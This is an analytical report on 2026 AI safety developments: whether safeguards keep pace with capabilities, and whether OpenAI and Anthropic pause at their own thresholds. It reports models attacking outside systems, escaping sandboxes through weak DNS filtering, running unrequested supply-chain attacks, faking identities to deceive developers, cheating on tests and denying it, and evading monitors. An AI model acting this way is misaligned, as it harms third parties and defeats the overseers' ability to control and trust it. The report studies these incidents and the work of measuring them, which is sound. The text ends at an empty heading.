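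It is unclear whether Anthropic's embedded evaluators have started work. On 5 November, METR published a report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, based on internal data and staff interviews, but Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described that review as separate from the embedded evaluators. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote, "We redacted a lot," and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details could help competitors move faster. METR stated that the redactions included some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

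thezvi points out that none of the four assessments at OpenAI checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. One of those is the promise Kwon made in Sydney, to tell affected parties immediately. For now, outsiders can test it only when a victim such as Services Australia publishes its own records.

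## Do safeguards improve as fast as capabilities?

The models that attacked outside systems in 2026 were much more capable than those of a year earlier, and laboratories have already released stronger ones. Controls have improved too, but no single measure covers both. Researchers measure capability by test scores and the length of the tasks a model can complete. They measure protection by how much effort it takes to defeat a safeguard, which models, uses and dangers it covers, and how quickly staff respond when something goes wrong. Nobody can convert hours of an attacker's effort into hours of task length, so these measures alone can't show whether controls have improved as fast as capabilities.

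Most published results on protection also concern misuse, where a person tries to get forbidden help from a model. In the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, the model itself was the attacker, and there is much less evidence about that danger over time. AISI did not introduce what it called the first benchmark to systematically test whether agents can break out of their sandboxes until March 2026.

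### How fast capability is growing

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of 214 minutes. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the series can no longer show how quickly the strongest models are improving.

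AISI applies METR's method to hacking. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months at the slowest. In May 2026 AISI reported that this length was doubling "every few months" and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. For METR's own tasks, at a stricter 80% success rate, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time at 4.2 months. These estimates depend partly on how much computing power agents are allowed to use, which AISI found changes both their scores and how fast the best models appear to improve.

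AISI's latest result shows how abruptly a score can change. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. OpenAI published Sol's system card on 9 July and Astra's eight weeks later, on 3 September.

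Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the newer Astra was also faster and cheaper, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

AISI ran these tests with the models' safeguards disabled. The network had automated protection on its machines but no human defenders. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems from the start, Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

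Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* supports that caution. Astra did better than Sol on tests against real software and hardware, and found previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any at the highest level.

### What it takes to defeat a safeguard

AISI's testers pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, a way to get a model to answer many kinds of requests it should refuse. By December 2025, they had found one in every system they had tested. AISI therefore measures how much expert time it takes to find one.

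In the best-known comparison, AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, against requests related to biological misuse. Testers defeated the earlier system's safeguards in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. The later system took more than seven hours, about forty times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

AISI's eight-month doubling time for the length of cyber tasks, given in the same report, implies growth of about 1.7-fold in six months. Taken at face value, protection improved more than 20 times as much as capability. But biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas, and the earlier system took ten minutes to defeat, which left a lot of room for improvement. The later system was still defeated within a working day, and an attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak until the company finds and blocks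 it.

The comparison may not show one company's progress. The UK Government described the improvement as "between model generations", which suggests successive models from the same developer, but AISI did not name the systems or say that they came from the same company. AISI also found large differences between companies' recent systems, and basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some of them.

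Protection also varies within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model whose safeguards took about five hours to defeat on biological misuse but only about ten minutes on other harmful requests. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to protect. Users can cheaply remove their trained refusals and switch off any added monitors, and the developer can't fix copies it no longer controls.

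AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attacks. When it compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition, the R² was 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the differences in resistance. AISI thinks protection depends mostly on how much a company spends on building and testing its defences. So a company can't count on its next model being harder to misuse just because it is more capable.

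Results from 2026 make AISI's main measure harder to interpret. In February, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can search for them, seven hours of expert time is a much weaker barrier than it was in 2025. A fair comparison would now need to include the computing cost, the number of attempts, and how soon the company notices the attempts.

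A company's safeguards also delay misuse for less time than they used to. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when malicious users can use it. Its length depends partly on how soon open-weight models gain the capability, because safeguards on those models are easy to remove. In 2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

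In October, AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models worked well as a safeguard, though further training by a user might undo it.

### What OpenAI's own tests show

The figures for Astra are more encouraging. OpenAI reports that in its test of jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol refused 59%. The failure rate therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, almost fivefold.

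Astra also did better against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. OpenAI says that resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an 18-fold reduction. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, an attacker would previously have needed about 18 attempts for an even chance of getting through, and would need about 330 against Astra. However, software can make 330 attempts very quickly, and an attacker who learns from failures would need fewer.

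Astra's high refusal rates on the fixed set of jailbreaks in its system card probably reflect more than memorised examples, because OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used to produce training data. But the attacking models had generated the prompts to defeat earlier versions of GPT, so older models were bound to do badly on them, which exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI also ran these tests without its products' classifiers, which it says make a jailbreak much more difficult.

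Safeguards can also get worse from one model to the next. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November after scrapping the previous version, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's admission that it saw "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and adjusted what the new models refuse in response. September's gains therefore did not fully carry over to a more capable model eleven weeks later.

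### Ability and conduct

A safeguard against misuse has to stop a person who wants to cause harm. When a model does harm that nobody requested, the question is about its conduct, meaning how it tends to use its abilities.

Before Astra's release, AISI tested its conduct in a simulation that touched no live systems, with the model's cyber classifiers switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, getting malicious code into software other people would install. Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute correct security reviews.

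The increase from 6.3% to 29.2% could reflect a change in ability, conduct or both, because a model has to attempt an attack and also succeed. Suppose both models made an attempt in 40% of runs. Success rates of about 16% for Sol and 73% for Astra would then produce almost exactly AISI's figures, with no difference in willingness. But AISI also found that Astra had a higher overall rate of unsanctioned attack activity, which suggests that its conduct in this setting was worse as well. The completed attacks alone are not enough to tell how much worse.

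Astra behaved better than its predecessors in some ways. It often asked permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a target that wasn't on the list.

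OpenAI's tests suggest the opposite. One, built after the Hugging Face intrusion, gives models difficult or impossible tasks and checks whether they stay within their authorised targets. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI for leaving the independent findings out of Astra's launch announcement, although the system card described them.

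| Test | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the Zero Energy network | AISI | No runs | All 11 completed runs |
| Refused jailbreaks for hacking | OpenAI | 59% | 91.5% |
| Went beyond its authorised targets | OpenAI | 48% | 0% |
| Serious misconduct flags in about 54,000 simulated coding tasks | OpenAI | 73 | 34 |
| Completed an unrequested simulated supply-chain attack | AISI | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |

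These results can all be correct. OpenAI knew how Sol had behaved in July and worked on the alignment of its successor, Astra, so Astra may have learned to respect limits in similar situations but not everywhere. AISI's simulation created a different incentive to break them. If this explanation is right, a developer's score on a failure it has already studied is a poor guide to how its model will behave in a new situation. AISI also drew on earlier incidents, and it says that finding kinds of failure not seen in earlier models remains an open problem.

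The attack rate does not estimate how often Astra would attack in ordinary use. OpenAI's standard safeguards should block this kind of attack, and AISI says the main limitation of its result is simulation awareness, which could raise or lower the rate. AISI still considers it possible that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation. Its own agents had done so on the real internet in July.

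Other conduct tests also give little reason to assume that models keep to their limits. In AISI's cyber evaluations, Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. When questioned afterwards, the models often did not admit it and described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

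A model's conduct determines how many attacks the remaining controls must stop. In 10,000 runs under AISI's conditions, Sol would complete about 630 attacks and Astra about 2,920. If containment stopped all but one in 1,000, it would let through about one attack from Sol and three from Astra. The laboratory would have more incidents with Astra even though its containment was no weaker.

### Growth between revisions

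How often a laboratory revises its controls matters because capability grows between revisions. In a simple model where capability doubles every T months and the laboratory revises its controls every R months, capability grows by a factor of 2^(R/T) from one revision to the next.

| Months between revisions (R) | Growth if capability doubles every 8 months | Growth if capability doubles every 4 months |
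|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 3 | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 6 | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 12 | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |

If capability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between revisions when a laboratory revises its controls once a year, and about 1.7-fold when it revises them every three months. If the doubling time falls from eight months to four, the laboratory has to revise its controls twice as often to keep the growth between revisions the same.

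Revisions also take time to build. If engineers design a control for today's model and take L months to finish it, capability will have grown by 2^((R+L)/T) before they replace it. If R and L are both three months and the doubling time T is four, capability grows 2.8-fold, as it would if the laboratory revised every six months and built instantly. AISI's experience with Zero Energy illustrates the delay. The build took five months, during which capability would have grown about 2.4-fold at a four-month doubling time.

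A laboratory can also build in a margin. A control that can withstand four times the present capability lasts two doublings, which is 16 months at the slower rate and eight at the faster one. An annual review would have been frequent enough at the slower rate but not at the faster one. In roughly this way, AISI's policy of allowing internet access during tests may have stayed in place after its margin ran out.

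The problem with the model is that task length doesn't measure danger. If an AI's time horizon goes from two hours to 16, it can complete tasks eight times as long, but nobody has shown that it can do eight times as much harm. An AI that can't quite break out of a sandbox does no damage outside it, but a slight improvement might let it do a great deal. A four-month doubling time implies that time horizons grew only about 1.4-fold between the publication of Sol's system card and Astra's, yet Zero Energy went from unsolved to solved in every completed run.

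Danger also depends on a model's conduct, its access and the strength of its target. During Anthropic's tests, Claude broke into real companies by exploiting only weak passwords and unprotected services, so a longer time horizon would have made little difference. A model with a long horizon and no access to anything important may be quite safe. METR's measure is also based on a 50% failure rate. That rate would be a serious drawback in a research assistant, but it may not matter to an attacker who can try repeatedly.

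Controls can also fail before capability has grown much. OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet about 47 hours after the company repaired Artifactory. The formula gives capability growth of about 1% over that time. The repair failed because it left another route open, and no schedule for revising controls would have helped unless somebody had found that route first.

### Where protection is catching up

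Some of the results already described give reason for optimism. Once a company knows about an attack and can test for it automatically, it can quickly reduce the attack's success rate, as OpenAI did with prompt injection. Simple measures can also work well against capable models. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access. If an agent is completely disconnected, its skill at attacking outside websites matters much less.

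Responses have also become faster. OpenAI has clearly removed much of the delay for cases its monitors detect. Control Room's 35 seconds can't be compared directly with the hours OpenAI needed in July, though, because much of that time passed before anyone decided to stop.

AI could also shorten the time between revisions. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that produces malicious instructions for them to resist. GPT-Red can generate attacks much faster than people could, and it improves as the underlying models do. AISI used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform. The UK Government gave its teams access to frontier models to check the code that departments publish. In these cases, more capable models help defenders, who may get to use them before attackers can.

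But finding a flaw protects people only once someone repairs it. Haigh advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and many take far longer. Safeguards can also slow the defence when a classifier can't distinguish an investigator from an intruder. Hugging Face turned to an open-weight Chinese model to analyse the July attack after the restrictions on American models interfered with its work.

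AI-assisted alignment research is harder to judge. A model can run experiments and review transcripts quickly, but someone has to decide which ideas are worth pursuing. In August Anthropic introduced TASTE, a test of how well models judge proposals for safety research. The model Anthropic tested agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases, Business Standard reports. If each case was a choice between two proposals, guessing would have produced 50% agreement. This suggests that AI can speed up safety research more easily than it can choose what to research.

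### Where protection lags

Uneven coverage is the best-documented weakness. A laboratory may have excellent classifiers for biology and much weaker ones for other dangers, and attackers will look for the weak ones. Safeguards can therefore improve on average while the least protected route stays open. Coverage in OpenAI's internal monitoring was also uneven before July.

Monitoring is also losing some of its value as laboratories extend it. After the decline with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitors in some tests. thezvi expects that monitoring models' reasoning will soon have little value in the cases that matter most, though he accepts that monitors that watch actions as well as reasoning could still catch particular escape attempts for now. He may be too pessimistic, but a company that responds to every incident with more monitoring of the same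 kind is relying on a safeguard that its own tests show is weakening.

Some safeguard tests are becoming too easy to measure further progress. OpenAI has retired two prompt-injection tests because recent models score so highly on them. In another test, which checks whether a user can override higher-priority instructions, Astra resists 99.99% of attempts. When nearly every model reaches the top score, a test can no longer distinguish a strong safeguard from one that merely resists old attacks. Capability tests have the same problem. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks from known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the material before, so it assembled 20 more recent flaws. While working on those, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

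Saturated tests of capabilities and safeguards both understate risk. A saturated capability test hides further growth, and a saturated safeguard test can make protection look complete when attackers have moved on to something the test doesn't include.

New tests can also measure the wrong thing. In a paper published on 13 November, Anthropic argued that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not show how a model behaves over a longer conversation. For example, a model that refuses every question about self-harm would score perfectly on refusals while failing people who need help. Anthropic recommends judging whole conversations and failing a model if any of its replies is inappropriate. Scores on this stricter test would not be comparable with older scores, so better measurement also makes it harder to track change over time.

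A new model can score the same as its predecessor on alignment tests and still be less safe. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of evaluation awareness. thezvi takes similar scores as evidence that safety is falling behind, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. His second reason is stronger, because if two models misbehave equally often, the one that can break into far better defended networks will do more damage. His first reason is plausible, but the increase in visible evaluation awareness doesn't show how much that awareness changed the scores.

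People close to the work mostly think safeguards are falling further behind capabilities. Mills reports, citing unnamed sources, that researchers have not found technical solutions for controlling the most advanced models, and that rapid progress has made some of these models difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote under his own name in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

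He sees evidence the public can't, and his judgement runs against his employer's commercial interest in releasing models quickly. He was supporting a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to pace development. In the revision model, slowing development so that the doubling time rises from four months to eight helps as much as revising every control twice as often.

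## Do companies stop when their own safety limits are reached?

In 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic published rules for holding back a model that becomes too dangerous for its protections. Both companies stopped work several times in 2026, mostly because something had gone wrong rather than because a model had reached a limit in those rules. By then Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause.

### How a threshold is supposed to work

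OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI says that a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human help.
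- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's staff run the tests, with some help from outside experts. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, senior leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development too. Under the 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI must also halt development of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards and security such a model needs.

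Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links its thresholds to sets of protections called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic's staff test a model, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide which level applies. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not provide the protections a model needed.

At both companies, the people who measure the danger and decide what to do about it work for the business that wants to release the model.

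### When tests cannot rule out danger

If a model fails an easy version of a dangerous task, staff can reasonably assume it would fail the hard version too. Once it passes the easy version, they need a harder test, which may not exist yet.

A few failures on the harder test don't show that a model lacks an ability either. That takes a great many failures, even though a single success can prove that the model has the ability. If a model fails all 20 attempts at a difficult attack, its true success rate could still be 14%, because a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of failing 20 times in a row (0.86²⁰). At that rate, an attacker who used the model 20 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

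In May 2025, Anthropic announced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*. It had not established that the model's capabilities related to biological and chemical weapons required them, but it could no longer rule that out.

OpenAI made a similar judgement about GPT-6 Astra on the night of 6 August 2026. After several days of tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that the model was Critical, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had doubts about Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, but expert-led assessments provided stronger evidence. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control. OpenAI designated the model Critical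 on 1 September.

OpenAI sensibly tightened controls before the tests were conclusive. A strict reading of its framework might suggest halting all development of Astra, but OpenAI paused only the activities that did not meet its new security requirements. It could argue that publishing those requirements specified the required safeguards, so the duty to halt ended almost as soon as it began.

OpenAI then judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and began releasing Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation. It initially limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Reaching OpenAI's highest threshold therefore led to stricter controls and some delay, but did not prevent the model's release.

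### The pauses of 2026

| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Staff could not check new training environments fast enough | Changes to the environments in use | About a month | A rebuilt checking process |
| OpenAI, disclosed 20 July | A model built for long tasks failed in ways that tests had missed | Staff access to the model | Not published | New tests, more alignment work and better monitoring |
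| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face intrusion | The intrusion and, later, signs that Astra might be Critical | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and more evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements | Varied by activity | Meeting the requirements |
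| Anthropic, disclosed 31 August | Followed Claude's break-ins during tests | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Anthropic tightened its rules for outside testers |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A model in training reached the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI, 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its permitted scope | The model's release | Permanently | None; OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead |
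| Anthropic, disclosed 24 November | Need for more security work | The start of pretraining for a recent model | Not published | More security work |

Only the pause of 7 August began purely because of a capability threshold. Most of the others followed bad behaviour by a model. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, High rather than Critical, so OpenAI's framework did not require the extra safeguards during development. In August OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and it plans to rewrite the framework.

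The model built for long tasks shows why a company can't rely on thresholds alone. OpenAI concluded from that model's failures that no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do, and that a company must therefore be able to suspend access after testing ends.

### August: hardening, then another escape

Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from generating output in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided separately when each kind of work could resume.

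In principle, this pause was to last until the safeguards were ready. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff would have to wait "as long as it takes to get there", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads were still waiting. The largest training run resumed ten days later, while OpenAI still held back some smaller experiments.

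The escape of 20 September came 23 days after that restart. While trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog, the model used weak filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to consult an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that a monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion, and it continued for about two and a half hours. If the alert had the highest priority, staff missed their own 30-minute limit by about two hours.

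OpenAI had made real improvements in August but had overestimated them. It set the conditions for restarting and judged for itself whether it had met them.

### September: a pause with a better test

OpenAI used the September pause to attack its own research environments with teams of agents, and researchers gave the agents code and hints. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the internet and found ways to communicate across barriers meant to separate them. They exploited unknown flaws in open-source software and OpenAI's own configuration mistakes.

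One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the flaw in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. The pause therefore also helped protect other Brotli users.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after patching the flaws and improving its monitoring and shutdown systems. According to ANI, the company concluded that its tests had revealed no easy way for agents to get online unnoticed. This is more useful than a general statement of confidence because it describes what the attackers tried to do. It doesn't rule out a difficult escape, or one that a monitor would notice. OpenAI also accepts that future models may find other gaps.

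No outside body is known to have approved the restart. Two days earlier, on 29 September, OpenAI had proposed stricter internal rules. Several senior managers, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review a safety case before a reinforcement learning run, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). The managers in charge of training would be judged on the run's safety in their performance reviews. A top-priority alert that nobody acknowledged in time would pause the run automatically.

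If three managers each have a 50% chance of recognising a dangerous run, and they judge independently, at least one would veto it 87.5% of the time. But if each also wrongly objects to 10% of safe runs, together they would block about 27% of them. The managers, who all work for the same chief executive, would then come under pressure to object less often. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external use of the finished model.

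### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent, which also made unauthorised behaviour a greater concern. Jain's quoted statement did not include a numerical threshold.

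The decision was a real sacrifice, since OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and did not release its replacement until 17 November. OpenAI also announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference and a White House meeting on AI, when it had an unusually strong interest in appearing careful. It could have acted both out of concern for safety and to improve its image.

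Holding back a release protects customers but does not necessarily protect anyone from accidents inside the laboratory. According to Mills, people in and around Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That policy would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because an internal-only model carried out most of it.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

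Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies on published safety goals, which Anthropic calls a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and on Risk Reports about its models.

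Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. A promise to stop regardless of what others did might therefore make the world less safe.

Critics reply that a company needs such a promise most when its rivals are close. A company with a comfortable lead can pause at little competitive risk, even if it never promised to. If several companies adopt the same exception, each can point to the others as its reason to continue. Outsiders also have difficulty telling who has a significant lead, because companies keep their best models private.

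The critics are right that the new policy binds Anthropic much less than the old one did. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused voluntarily later in the year, so Transformer, a publication about AI policy, was premature in headlining its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. But those were temporary pauses to fix particular problems, while the old promise also covered the much harder case in which a company doesn't know how to make its next model safe and might have to wait a long time to find out.

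OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. Under the 2025 version, the company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

### Does stopping alone make anyone safer?

The competition argument depends on how much work moves to other companies when one stops. Suppose a careful company has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a year and a careless rival has a 6% chance. Together they cause 0.08 accidents a year on average. If the careful company stops and its rival takes over all of its work, the rival does twice as much and the average rises to 0.12. If none of the work moves, the average falls to 0.06.

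If a third of the work moves to the rival, the rival's accidents rise from 0.06 to 0.08, which cancels out the benefit of the pause. Stopping alone helps if less than a third moves and does harm if more does. The figures are invented, but they show that the argument requires both that the rival is more careless and that the work moves.

Little work can move to rivals during a two-week pause, because customers can keep using the models already on sale and a rival can't build a data centre in that time. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a company that stopped completely for 25 days, the combined length of OpenAI's August and September training pauses, would fall about 15% behind on that measure. OpenAI probably lost less, because it continued some of its work. If a company stopped for six months, its rivals' models could complete tasks 2.8 times as long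 as its own could.

OpenAI says its new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it released Astra within weeks of the first training pause and another model within seven weeks of the second. A company can evidently tolerate short pauses, but nothing in 2026 tested whether one would stop for half a year while its rivals continued.

The argument is also much weaker for accidents than for misuse. If a criminal can get the same help from a rival's model, one company's restraint may achieve little. But an agent that escapes from OpenAI's network escapes because of OpenAI's own faults, which are no less dangerous when a rival is careless too. If OpenAI had stopped its cyber tests in early July until it understood what its agents were doing, Hugging Face would almost certainly have avoided that attack, whatever other companies were doing.

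Commercial pressure still makes even a short pause harder to order. Before July, two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring, and the executives cited release dates in response. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, and a listed company has to explain a delayed product to its shareholders. A rule agreed in advance helps because executives don't have to justify each pause from scratch.

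### Amodei's plan

Joint limits would remove much of the disadvantage of stopping alone. In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving far faster than political institutions could. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he proposed three steps. Companies would admit embedded outside evaluators, then coordinate on the pace of development, and governments would cooperate internationally. The first step was the only one Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others.

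The order makes sense, because a company will keep to a shared limit only if it trusts its rivals to do the same, and evaluators with good access could check whether they do. The evaluators now at OpenAI have limited tasks and cannot search the company freely, so they could not yet confirm that it was keeping to such a limit.

Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the development of frontier models, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds them, posted that Amodei was right. Neither had to accept a limit to give his support.

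### Pachocki's common measure

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a way to define such a limit in a post called "Perplexity and Intelligence". Companies would compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and agree not to cross a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in a test document, the model gives a probability p to the token that comes next. The log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over all the tokens, so a lower figure means better prediction. Raising e to the power of minus the log-perplexity gives the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigned to the correct token.

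The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures, which OpenAI measured on company code it had kept out of training. The last column assumes OpenAI used natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% |
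| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | About 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

Small improvements in prediction have thus accompanied large changes in what models can do. Perplexity also has practical advantages over ordinary tests. A company can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and it remains informative as models improve, whereas many benchmarks have stopped being informative because models reached perfect scores. A model would probably also find a perplexity measurement harder to recognise and manipulate than a test of dangerous behaviour.

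Pachocki acknowledged several weaknesses in the measure. Companies use different training data and test sets, it doesn't correspond to particular tasks, and nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach. Models can also become more capable by reasoning at length, without a change in perplexity. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* adds that companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare.

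The fourth weakness matters most for the failures of 2026. Much of the behaviour behind them seems to have come from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. A company could stay within a perplexity limit and still train the same model to be more persistent and better at hacking. Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements, and without those the limit would be of little use against this danger.

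Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply. Without a number, the proposal doesn't bind OpenAI or anyone else. Yet he expects that AI could help make fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that monitoring might not keep up, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*.

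OpenAI did give up some secrecy by publishing its figures, which show competitors how far it has got. Altman called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that he wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models and test their safety cases by the time the models are first used. But neither the post nor the early coverage named another developer that had agreed to a limit.

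In a later post, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for a series of thresholds where developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the post. Altman and Brockman did not specify the threshold or the pass mark. OpenAI's own models have recently become harder to monitor, so a strict version of this check could stop OpenAI first.

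### Opposition to a slowdown

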